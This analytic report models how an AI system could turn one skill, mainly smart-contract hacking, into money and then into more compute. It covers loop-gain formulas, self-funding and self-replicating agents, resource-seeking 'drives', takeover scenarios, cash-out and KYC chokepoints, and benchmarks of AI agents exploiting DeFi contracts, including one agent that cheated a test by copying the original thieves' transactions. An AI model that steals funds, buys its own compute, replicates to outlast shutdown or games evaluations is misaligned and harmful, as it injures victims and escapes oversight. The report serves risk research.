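# Turning one strong capability into money, computing power and more capability: how such loops work and what limits them

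## What the loop is and what it is made of

An AI system, or a group of people who control one, may be far better than everyone else at a single skill and unremarkable at the rest. If that skill earns money, the money can buy computing power, which is one of the main things that make AI systems more capable. A more capable system may then earn more. Writers on the risks of AI have discussed versions of this loop since the late 2000s, because it could turn a narrow advantage into a broad one. AI companies openly run a lawful version of it. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much value is lost at each step and how long each step takes.

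Suppose a system is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It finds one in an online service that holds customers' cryptocurrency, and uses it to move tokens with a market price of $10 million into its own wallet (the sums here are invented). Few sellers of computing power will accept the tokens, because anyone can see on a public record where they came from. So the system, or the people working with it, swaps them through a string of intermediaries for $6 million in money that sellers do accept, and rents AI chips with it for some months. The system uses the chips to run many more instances of itself, all looking for flaws at once, or to train a better model, and then the search begins again.

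### The four conversions

A conversion is one step of the loop, at which one kind of resource becomes another. The example contains four.

| Conversion | In the example | Where value or time goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to gross proceeds | The flaw yields tokens priced at $10 million | Failed attempts; defenders who repair the flaw; rivals who find it first |
| Proceeds to spendable money | The tokens become $6 million | Freezes, fees, discounts, weeks of waiting |
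| Money to compute | The $6 million rents AI chips | Mark-ups, shortages, sellers who turn the customer away |
| Compute to capability | The chips run more instances or train a better model | Idle chips, failed training runs, instances that repeat each other's work |

The starting capability is the skill that begins the loop, which in this example is finding flaws. It could also be trading or programming, though some of the steps would then look quite different. Conversion loss is the share of value lost in a conversion. In the example, 40 per cent is lost in turning the stolen tokens into spendable money. Saturation is the fall in income from each further hour of effort as the easy flaws run out, defenders learn and rivals copy the method.

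### Training, copies and chips

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the user's input. To set the weights, the developer feeds in a batch of text and the model predicts each fragment from the ones before it. A program measures the error in the predictions and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over an enormous amount of text. Developers often add further rounds of training in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

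Running the model is separate from training it. The weights stay fixed while one or more chips compute an answer fragment by fragment, doing roughly one multiplication and one addition per fragment for every weight in use. Each running instance is called a copy. Because the weights are a computer file, any number of copies can start from the same file, and each extra copy needs chip time but no new training.

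Both activities consist mostly of huge numbers of near-identical multiplications that can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and other AI chips suit this work because they do thousands of multiplications at once and have fast memory to keep them supplied with data. An ordinary processor is badly suited to it because it works through varied instructions a few at a time. In this report, "compute" means processing power of this kind, usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour.

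Copies of a model can run on scattered machines that never communicate. Training a large model is harder to spread out because each update to the weights uses results from all the chips, so the chips need very fast links. Frontier-scale compute means enough connected chips to train a model comparable to the strongest of its time. An actor with modest funds can pay to run more copies long before it can buy frontier-scale compute.

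An agent can also improve more cheaply, without changing its weights. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that earn enough to cover their own costs, describes an agent that tracks its profits, failures and the platforms that have banned it. The agent proposes changes to its strategy and tools, tries them in an isolated test environment, adopts the ones that work and reverses them if results get worse. The paper also reports that this remains unreliable, because attempts at self-improvement can break behaviour that worked before.

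### Cryptocurrency, stablecoins and identity checks

A cryptocurrency is a shared record of who holds how many tokens, which a network of computers maintains without a central bank. To move tokens, a holder needs only a secret number, called the key. Qu and colleagues point out that, unlike with a bank account, whoever has the key to a cryptographic wallet controls the funds, whether that is a person or a piece of software, and the network's own rules give nobody a way to switch the wallet off. A system is permissionless if anyone with the right software or keys can use it without an operator's approval.

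That freedom has limits. The record is usually public, so investigators can follow stolen tokens from wallet to wallet. Many tokens also swing in price, so a good deal of business uses stablecoins, which are meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company usually issues these and can freeze them.

The holder of illicit tokens eventually has to cash out, or exchange them for money that sellers will accept. Banks, and exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, generally have a legal duty to establish who their customers are, known as "know your customer" or KYC. Firms that rent out chips often do something similar in practice, if only by asking for a payment card. A step of the loop is a chokepoint if it depends on a few such intermediaries that are hard to replace and can refuse, delay or freeze transactions.

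The second and third conversions are therefore uneven, because an AI system can hold money without anyone's permission but runs on hardware that somebody owns. Qu and colleagues identify this as the weak point of any agent that has funds but runs in only one place. Anyone who shuts down the machine, or closes the account behind it, disables the agent no matter how much money it has.

### Where the idea comes from

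The idea of the loop began with its motive. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), his published transcript of a talk on the paper, predicted that such a robot would try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later argued that because the robot needs computing power for its algorithms and would benefit from chess books and tutors, it will form subgoals of getting more computing power and more money, by robbing banks if necessary. Omohundro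 added that the robot will prefer to get them sooner, because it can then use them for longer.

This argument is about what a goal-directed system would want. It leaves out prices and the possibility that sellers might refuse, so it cannot show that the loop would work. The loop also doesn't depend on this argument, since a company or a criminal gang has its own reasons to seek money and compute.

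In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group, summarizes the chapter. According to the summary, an AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and economic productivity to make money, and an AI with some narrow skills could use them to produce others. A commenter on the post suggested that an AI could raise a lot of money through hacking or economic skill, and that with this money and merely human powers of persuasion, it could probably get human AI researchers to help.

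Bostrom, though, counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A starting capability, as the term is used here, is much weaker. Its owner is well ahead of others at one thing, but the others can still respond. An exchange in the same discussion shows why their ability to respond matters. One participant feared an AI that could make trillions of dollars by trading shares, and another replied that the world would permanently shut its stock markets before it would tolerate such dominance by a single actor.

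The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, disputed the underlying assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that separates humans from other apes and the great power that came with it. Davis answered that a much larger increase in brain size had come earlier and had no such effect. His objection matters here because, even if more compute reliably produces more capability, the extra capability may not bring in the extra income needed to close the loop.

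By 2023 researchers were trying to measure the parts of the loop. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the testing organisation METR, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can, without help, earn an income from honest freelance jobs or online crime; turn that income or other assets into more computing power; set up its weights and the software around them on new machines and improve itself; and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. The definition does not require the system to escape from its developer, because someone else might leak or steal the weights.

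That list includes three of the four conversions. It leaves out cash-out, since money counts as money as soon as the system has made it. The tests had a similar gap. Kinniment and colleagues gave twelve tasks to four agents built on the GPT-4 and Claude models of early 2023. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a model on a rented server and stealing a student's login by email. The agents completed only the easiest, though that result is now dated. Because the agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, the testers supplied ready-made accounts for most tasks, including those for renting servers. This let the testers examine the technical steps one at a time, but it also removed from most tasks the point at which a provider asks who the customer is.

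### Who runs the loop

The loop is easiest for a lawful company to run. Customers pay it in ordinary currency, it can show a bank its registered name and directors, and it can sign multi-year contracts for chips. Its losses are different and come from wages, taxes and competitors who cut prices. It can also raise money from investors. Growth paid for with that money doesn't come from the loop, so it is harder to tell how much growth the loop has produced.

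Criminals who use AI have legal identities but must avoid linking them to the money. They can borrow names, set up shell companies or meet a broker in person. They can also go to prison, and they want to enjoy what they steal, so they spend some of the proceeds on themselves instead of on computing power.

An AI that doesn't work on behalf of any person or organisation has no legal identity. Qu and colleagues call such a system a self-sovereign agent and expect it to rely on cryptocurrency because banks would be so hard for it to use. They think one could exist in the near term, but accept that there is no complete example yet, partly because it is difficult for such a system to earn enough. Some chatbots with their own wallets are partial examples, but most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke tokens known as meme coins, and a change in one platform's rules can end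 that income.

The difference between an independent AI and somebody's tool can be small, and it often depends on who controls the money. If every copy of an agent keeps its own earnings, the developer has neither control nor profit. If all copies share a wallet that the developer set up, the developer can cut off their funds by emptying it. Qu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each copy keeps what it needs and pays the developer part of the surplus as a kind of tax. They expect arrangements that profit the developer to appear first. Money paid to the developer buys no compute for the agent unless the developer sends it back, so an agent that earns well for its developer may grow slowly or not at all.

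### What the loop is not

A theft becomes part of a loop when the thieves spend the money on compute that gives them more capability for the next attempt. For example, a $100,000 theft could pay for more copies of their AI system, which then steal $150,000. If the thieves leave the tokens in a wallet or spend the money on something other than compute, their next attempt starts with the same capability as the last. Even a $1 billion theft adds nothing to the AI system's capability if the money goes into a state's budget.

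An AI system might also become more capable without buying anything, by finding better algorithms for the chips it already has. Omohundro treats this separately from acquiring resources because an efficiency improvement uses resources once but brings benefits for as long as the system runs. No bank, exchange or chip seller takes part, so none of them could stop it. The two processes meet at the last conversion, where a better algorithm gets more out of each GPU-hour bought. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, a participant made this distinction about the share-trading AI, saying that its explosive growth would come from paying for more labour, not from the AI's own work on itself.

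Bare self-copying is different again. A program that installs itself on hacked machines obtains compute without money and skips the two middle conversions altogether. But numbers alone add little, since a thousand copies that search the same code for the same flaw will find it once. Qu and colleagues keep survival by copying apart from self-funding and give each its own condition. A family of copies persists if new copies start up faster than defenders take old ones down. An agent funds itself if

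E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue that it can expect over some period, and the costs over the same period are those of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. A worm can meet the copying condition and earn nothing, while a profitable agent on a single server can meet the funding condition and vanish when the host pulls the plug. Nor does the funding condition amount to growth. An agent whose revenue exactly equals its costs could run for years and stay the same size; to get larger it needs a surplus, and the surplus has to go back into compute that raises what the agent can earn.

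## When the loop grows and how fast

An actor that reinvests its income grows only if a full turn of the loop yields more compute than it used up. Loop gain, written G, is the ratio between the two:

G = r × k × b × u

Here r is the gross income that a dollar's worth of compute earns in one cycle, k is the share of that income left after cash-out, b is the compute a dollar buys relative to what it would buy at list price, and u is the share of compute the actor uses to earn money. The loop grows if G is above one and shrinks if it is below one. The value of r differs between theft and freelance work, k depends on how easily others can trace the proceeds, and b depends on how soon the buyer needs the chips.

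The formula assumes that the actor rents its compute, so at the end of the cycle it has only what its income can buy. If the actor owns its chips, they keep part of their value, which adds to G. Compute that isn't earning income may sit idle or be used to train a better model. Using it for training instead of earning lowers G in the current cycle but may raise r in later ones.

### A worked example

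All the numbers in this example are invented. An actor starts with $100,000 of compute, uses 80 per cent of it to earn money (u = 0.8), loses half of its income when cashing out (k = 0.5) and pays 50 per cent above list price for chips (b = 2/3).

| | r = 3 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute put to earning | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Gross income | $240,000 | $400,000 |
| Money left after cash-out | $120,000 | $200,000 |
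| Compute bought, at list price | $80,000 | $133,000 |
| Loop gain G | 0.8 | 1.33 |

With r at 3, the actor triples every dollar it puts to work but still ends the cycle with a fifth less compute. It needs an r of 3.75, which is 1 / (k × b × u), to keep its compute constant. Because the factors multiply, the same proportional improvement in any of them has the same effect on G. Eliminating the cash-out loss would help as much as doubling the income.

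How fast the loop grows also depends on the cycle time T:

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses an equivalent formula for AI research and calls T the "generation time". With r at 5, the actor's compute doubles in about 145 days if a cycle takes 60 days and in about 17 days if it takes 7.

A fast cycle can make up for heavy losses, as long as G stays above one. Suppose that cashing out patiently let the actor keep 80 per cent of its income instead of 50, but lengthened the cycle from 7 days to 60. G would rise from 1.33 to 2.13, but the doubling time would also rise, from 17 days to 55, so the actor would grow faster by accepting the larger loss. If it kept less than 37.5 per cent, G would fall below one, and faster cycles would make the loop shrink faster.

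These figures hold only while r stays constant. Over a year, the 60-day cycle would multiply the actor's compute almost sixfold. The weekly cycle would multiply it more than three million times, turning $100,000 of compute into over $300 billion. No stock of software flaws or mispriced shares could yield that much, so r would have to fall long before the end of the year. A drop of a quarter, from 5 to 3.75, would be enough to stop the growth.

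### Paying one's way

An actor can cover its costs without growing, and it can grow at a steady rate without accelerating. Evidence that an actor has reached one of these thresholds is not evidence that it can reach the next.

The lowest threshold is Qu and colleagues' funding condition for a self-sovereign agent, which requires expected revenue to at least cover costs. An agent whose expected revenue equals its costs has a loop gain of one. It is hard to tell whether current agents meet even this condition, because an agent may finish a paid task and still lose money on it, and Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmarks measure revenue and operating costs together.

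To survive the loss of any one server, the agent must also meet the copying condition, which requires new copies to start faster than defenders remove old ones. Qu and colleagues treat this as a further stage of independence after self-funding. In the last stage, the agent also revises its own strategy and code as conditions change.

Money links the two conditions, since copies can multiply only as fast as they can pay for new ones. If each copy earns twice its server's rent and a new copy needs a month's rent in advance, each copy can fund one new copy a month. The population then shrinks if defenders find and remove the average copy in less than a month, even though every copy is profitable while it runs.

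### Steady growth

Growth needs more than a surplus, because an agent's average income can be high while the income from additional compute is close to zero. Suppose an agent spends $1,000 a month on compute and earns $3,000 from its only customer. When it doubles its compute, its income rises to $3,100. It still earns $1,100 more than it spends, but the second $1,000 of compute added only $100 of income. Steady exponential growth requires additional compute to keep earning at the same rate as the compute before it, so that G stays above one as the agent grows, and saturation makes this harder.

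Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built EternalSeedBox, a system that shows the mechanics of such growth. It is a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos over the BitTorrent file-sharing network. Each server, or node, has its own Bitcoin wallet and rents its machine from SporeStack, a marketplace that accepts Bitcoin. A person sets up the first node, and the nodes then pay for and install all the others. They follow fixed rules, so the experiment concerns the economics of copying, not the abilities of an AI model.

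Every 12 hours each node works through a short list of decisions:

- If it has less than two days of prepaid time left, it sends its Bitcoin to the richest live node that it knows of and lets its lease run out.
- If it has less than 30 days left, it buys more time.
- If it can afford a child and would still have enough in reserve, it rents a server, installs the software there and starts the child.
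- Otherwise it waits.

By default, "enough in reserve" means 90 days of running costs. The child receives a 30-day lease and 40 per cent of the Bitcoin its parent has left after paying for it. Each node also inherits a setting called caution, which raises or lowers the reserve it needs and changes slightly at random with each birth.

Renting a large fleet for months would have been slow and expensive, so Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the node software against a private Bitcoin network and a stand-in for SporeStack. Each simulated day lasted about 22 seconds. In one run they gave the first node EUR 10,000 and no further income. The fleet grew to 33 nodes within 25 simulated days and added no more after that. The first node stopped running on day 49 and the last on day 153.

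The number of nodes grew explosively during those first 25 days, but the fleet was dividing a fixed sum among more and more servers. A node costs EUR 3.27 a day, so EUR 10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of one node's operation, however many nodes share it. Loop gain was zero throughout because r was zero.

In the other run the nodes did receive an income, and the fleet held between about 40 and 80 live nodes for 510 simulated days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. But the income came from the experimenters, not from customers. They set the payments at ten times the fleet's rent, partly because their test network lost about half of all payments on the way. They also scaled the total to the number of nodes, so income per node stayed roughly the same however large the fleet became, which ruled out saturation by design. The range of 40 to 80 nodes also resulted from the experimenters' controls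 rather than a natural balance between income and costs. Their computer could not handle many more nodes, so they stopped the payments whenever the fleet reached 60 and resumed them when it had fallen to 40.

The run is good evidence that software can rent servers, pay for them and replace the ones that expire, as long as r stays high, but it is not evidence about whether r would be high. At EUR 3.27 per node per day, users would have to pay about EUR 241 a month to store a terabyte, roughly ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse suggest that people whose material other hosts refuse might pay this, but leave the payment system to future work.

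While money was coming in, nodes set to be less cautious reproduced about 50 per cent faster than more cautious ones. Unexpectedly, the more cautious nodes also died slightly more often when the payments stopped, even though they had larger reserves. Dogariu and Pouwelse think the pauses were probably too short for reserves to matter. If so, a population of self-funding copies would tend to fill up with copies that keep little in reserve while income is good, and a long fall in income could then kill many of them.

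### Self-sustaining acceleration

Growth at a constant rate can be fast, but accounts of an AI system that suddenly outgrows everyone else usually rely on a growth rate that keeps rising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, warns against inferring a rising rate from growth at a constant one. A feedback loop does not by itself determine how fast anything grows, since compute, energy, data, experiments and human decisions may all limit growth.

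In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what acceleration would require. They begin with AI research, where better algorithms make AI systems more capable and those systems help find better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate rises as the technology improves while outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed.

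Their measure of the strength of each step is its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one per cent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that algorithms which are 1 per cent more efficient make AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and that systems which are 1 per cent more capable speed up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.8 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect the pace of new ones directly, by giving researchers more to build on or by using up the easy ideas. If that effect has an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.7. (These numbers are invented too.)

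Growth accelerates only if the total elasticity is above one. At exactly one, growth is exponential, and below one the growth rate falls as the technology improves. A total elasticity below one differs from a loop gain below one. A technology with a total elasticity of 0.7 keeps improving, though its growth rate falls, while an actor with a loop gain of 0.7 loses 30% of its compute every cycle.

Money complicates the calculation because income can add to several stocks at once: compute for training, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and data. Each stock may speed up the growth of the others. The condition for acceleration then depends on a matrix, a table showing, for every pair of stocks, the percentage by which one accumulates faster when the other is 1 per cent larger. Growth accelerates only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds one. This eigenvalue is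 the factor by which small percentage increases in the stocks are multiplied on each pass through the table, once their proportions settle.

Loops that are too weak to sustain themselves alone can do so in combination. Suppose the stocks of algorithms and compute each have an elasticity of 0.5 on their own further growth. Either alone would slow down. If each also has an elasticity of 0.6 on the growth of the other, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1 and the two together accelerate.

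Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop the general version of this model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They find that two kinds of feedback can overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one field of research helps others, and economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. This result depends on assuming that software research is fully automated, and the infinite growth is a mathematical property of the model.

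One part of the combined condition describes almost exactly the loop from capability to money to compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop can accelerate without any new algorithms if

y × (t + q) > 1

where y is the elasticity of income with respect to capability, t the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute, and q the elasticity of capability with respect to data. Income may mean a whole country's output or the revenue of a single firm. If 1 per cent more compute and data makes a system only slightly more capable, each gain in capability has to bring in a disproportionate amount of money.

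Constant percentage losses in conversion don't affect this condition. A thief who always loses half the proceeds has the same elasticities as one who loses nothing, because a 1 per cent larger theft still buys 1 per cent more compute. Losses weaken acceleration only if the share lost rises with the sum, for example because large transfers attract more attention. But the condition includes only what the actor adds to its stocks, and rented compute runs out, so an actor with a loop gain below one may run out of money before its elasticities matter.

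### What a minimum cycle time does

Continuous equations, like those behind the six-year result, make infinite growth look easier than it is. A real loop moves in steps, because nobody can reinvest income before it arrives. Ord shows that growth in such a loop can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each step takes shrinks towards zero fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example. If computer speeds double in two years, and AI researchers running on the faster machines then need one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

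If cycles can't get shorter than some minimum length, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so growth can't become infinite in that time, however much each cycle adds. Growth can still accelerate as long as G keeps rising. Once G also levels off, growth becomes exponential, possibly at a much higher rate than before. Ord thinks such a minimum is particularly likely in AI research, where some improvements take seconds but others, such as a new way of making chips, take decades.

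The loop through money also has slow steps. A more capable system may find flaws in software sooner, but it still has to wait for a payment to clear, a chip order to arrive or a training run to finish. As it speeds up the steps it controls, the remaining ones take up a larger share of each cycle's time.

### How close AI research is to accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether AI research has already crossed the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. One point on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive models from the AI company Anthropic.

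The estimate starts from past data, which suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly trebled each year, so it has taken a trebling of effort to treble efficiency. Trebling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to treble research effort again without more people or chips, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

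Cunningham and colleagues estimate the productivity gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. In 2026 Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff judged their own productivity and the figure covers engineering tasks, which are only part of research. They conclude that AI research is probably not accelerating by itself yet, but add that the gain per point appears to be rising.

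The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is uncertain. The required gain depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of recent progress from threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the required gain falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If algorithms have not improved correspondingly faster, each unit of effort now achieves less and the required gain is above 15 per cent. Outsiders cannot settle this because they do not know how the companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers.

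The calibration also treats better algorithms as equally useful at every scale, but there is evidence that much algorithmic progress helps mainly in very large training runs. If so, an AI system that discovered excellent algorithms would gain little from them until it had more chips, and research alone could not drive the loop for long. Actors with little compute would gain even less.

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of the calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect them to be slower. This is the most important omission for the loop through money. Including the economic loops would raise the total strength by an amount that nobody has measured well, so the calibration cannot rule out acceleration in a company that reinvests its revenue. It is even less informative about a hacker or a trader, whose income depends on an opportunity that may run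 out.

### Who keeps the gains

Attempts to calculate such returns date back at least to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. He saw the central issue as the returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much additional mental work an AI gets back when it puts its mental work into better algorithms or more hardware. He proposed that all sides of the debate write down the return curves they assume, so that others could test them against history, from the evolution of the human brain to the progress of chess programs.

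The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky since 2008, objected that an AI project would not keep its returns to itself. He argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements by many firms that trade with and learn from one another. In his view, the gains spread, the whole economy grows faster, and no single project gets far ahead of it.

The whole economy could still grow rapidly even if Hanson's objection is right. Trammell and Korinek review economic models in which AI can do essentially all work. They find that machines able to produce more machines would raise the growth rate dramatically, even without improving themselves. Automated research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. These results apply to a whole economy, which makes its own chips, but a single actor has to buy chips from others and compete to sell its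 services. If rivals gain the same skill, they lower r by taking the same opportunities and b by bidding for the same chips.

Much depends on how many cycles the actor can complete before others catch up. With the invented numbers from earlier and r at 5, a six-month lead multiplies the actor's compute by about 2.4 if each cycle takes 60 days. Weekly cycles would multiply it by about 1,800, if the opportunity were large enough to last.

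## Hacking and theft as a source of income

For a hacker, r depends on how much money a flaw gives access to and how much compute it takes to find one. Researchers can measure both most easily in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold tokens and pay them out according to fixed rules. Decentralised finance (DeFi), which people use to trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency without a bank, consists largely of such programs. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* put DeFi's size in May 2026 at $130 billion.

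### From a flaw to the money

A flaw in ordinary software rarely earns a hacker money by itself. It may let them into a company's network, but they still have to find something worth taking, and then find a buyer or persuade the company to pay a ransom. A smart contract holds the money itself, so someone who spots a mistake in its rules may be able to make it pay them, and no employee reviews the payment. In November 2025 an attacker took over $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies, by exploiting an error in how its code rounded numbers.

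A smart contract's code is usually public, and so is the amount of money it holds. A hacker can copy the current state of the blockchain onto a private machine and rehearse the theft there to see whether it works and how much it would yield. The rehearsal gives an AI agent a clear signal of success or failure after every attempt, and it lets researchers put a dollar value on a flaw without risking real money. In a study Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues chose smart contracts because pricing flaws in other software takes a lot of guesswork about victims and consequences.

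The dollar figures from such simulations are gross income, with tokens valued at market prices and no deduction for what a thief would later lose to freezing and tracing. Xiao and colleagues also gave each agent a starting balance of a million of the blockchain's main tokens. No small actor has that much, although real attackers can often borrow large sums for the length of a single transaction.

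### Replaying past thefts

Most studies test agents on smart contracts that somebody has already robbed. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built A1, which connects a general-purpose language model to tools for reading and testing contracts. The model studies a contract and writes a program meant to take money from it. A1 runs the program on a copy of the blockchain from before the real theft and reports the result to the model, which has five attempts.

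Gervais and Zhou tested their agent, A1, on 36 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. They ran it twice on each contract with each of six models from 2025. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the contracts. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54 per cent of its runs, at an average cost of $3.59 per run. All 432 runs together cost $335, and the most lucrative attack on each contract added up to $9.33 million. One contract accounted for $8.59 million of that, and the median for the 26 contracts was about $6,300. Five of the 26 yielded nothing, because A1 had found the flaw but no profitable way to use it. These figures may be low, because A1 looked for any profit rather than the largest. The real thief took $40.8 million from the contract that yielded A1 $8.59 million.

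Xiao and colleagues assembled a larger set, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with up to eight attempts per contract, exploited 207 of them and took $550 million in simulation. The models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at thefts after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts, or 56 per cent, taking up to $4.6 million in simulation.

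On the thefts of 2025, the amount the best models could take had doubled about every 1.3 months over the preceding year. Xiao and colleagues expect this to level off. Two contracts account for 92 per cent of the value, so the trend largely reflects when models first managed to exploit those two and how much they took from them. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of them. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million using the same flaw, because it also looked for other places where the flaw occurred. In this case a more capable model brought in more income, as the last step of the loop requires. In general, though, the takings depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the complexity of an attack and the amount it yielded.

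OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that the company built with Paradigm, an investment firm. It uses 117 smart contract flaws that human auditors had found, mostly in public competitions. When asked to drain funds from the contracts, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3 per cent. The contracts ran on an empty local blockchain, so the attacks earned no money to compare with their costs. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that sells contract audits, reviewed the data and said that at least four of the flaws labelled as severe cannot be exploited in practice. Models were much worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The best detection score was 45.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*.

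By June 2026, exploiting a known flaw cost very little. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulations of 200 past thefts. GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at $2.39 per case, and on average captured 44 per cent of what the real thief had taken. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per case.

The agents in this test were given the type of flaw in each contract and its location in the code. When they had to find these themselves, the best model succeeded in 37.5 per cent of cases. Opus 4.7 found 36 per cent of the flaws behind older thefts but only 21 per cent of those from 2025 onwards, which its training data did not cover. Huang and colleagues also had permission to switch off some models' safety filters, so an ordinary customer might be refused the same help.

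Replays can leak the answer in other ways. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, a16z crypto, which invests in the industry, tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 20 past thefts without describing the flaws. The agent succeeded on ten, but the testers then discovered that it had looked up the original thieves' transactions and worked from those.

### What a search for new flaws earns

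A real thief doesn't know in advance which contracts have flaws, and most have none that an agent can exploit. To include the cost of searching, Xiao and colleagues also ran agents on contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025 and kept the 2,849 that issued a token, had recent trades and published source code, and had at least $1,000 available to trade against the token.

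GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each examined all of these contracts once, and both found the same two flaws, worth a total of $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

| Test | What the agent started from | Simulated takings | Running cost | Taken per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 200 robbed contracts, with the kind and place of each flaw | $57.4 million | about $480 | about $120,000 |
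| Gervais and Zhou, six models | 36 robbed contracts | $9.33 million | $335 | about $28,000 |
| Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5 | 2,849 live contracts with no known flaws | $3,694 | $3,476 | $1.06 |

The models, contracts and dates differ, but no plausible difference in skill could explain a gap this large. Nearly all of it comes from the search and from using a collection of past thefts, which includes the rare contracts that held millions. Only the last row comes close to measuring r.

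With r at 1.06, combined losses of 6 per cent in cashing out, buying compute and putting it to work would stop the loop from growing. The hypothetical losses in the earlier example leave the actor about 27 cents of working compute for every dollar of income, which would make loop gain 0.28. But r can change quickly. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it and would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available for trading against the token. If the agents had searched in June at the same cost, r would have been about 5.8 and loop gain about 1.5.

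Searching has also become cheaper. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens (the text fragments that a model reads and writes) needed for a successful attack fell by about 70 per cent over four generations of Claude models. They expect thieves to save more by skipping unpromising contracts, because most of the cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing.

Gervais and Zhou offer a simple model of such a search, in which an attacker and a defender use the same system and each wins half of the races to a flaw. In the notation used here, the attacker's income per dollar of compute is

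r = ρ × V / (2 × c)

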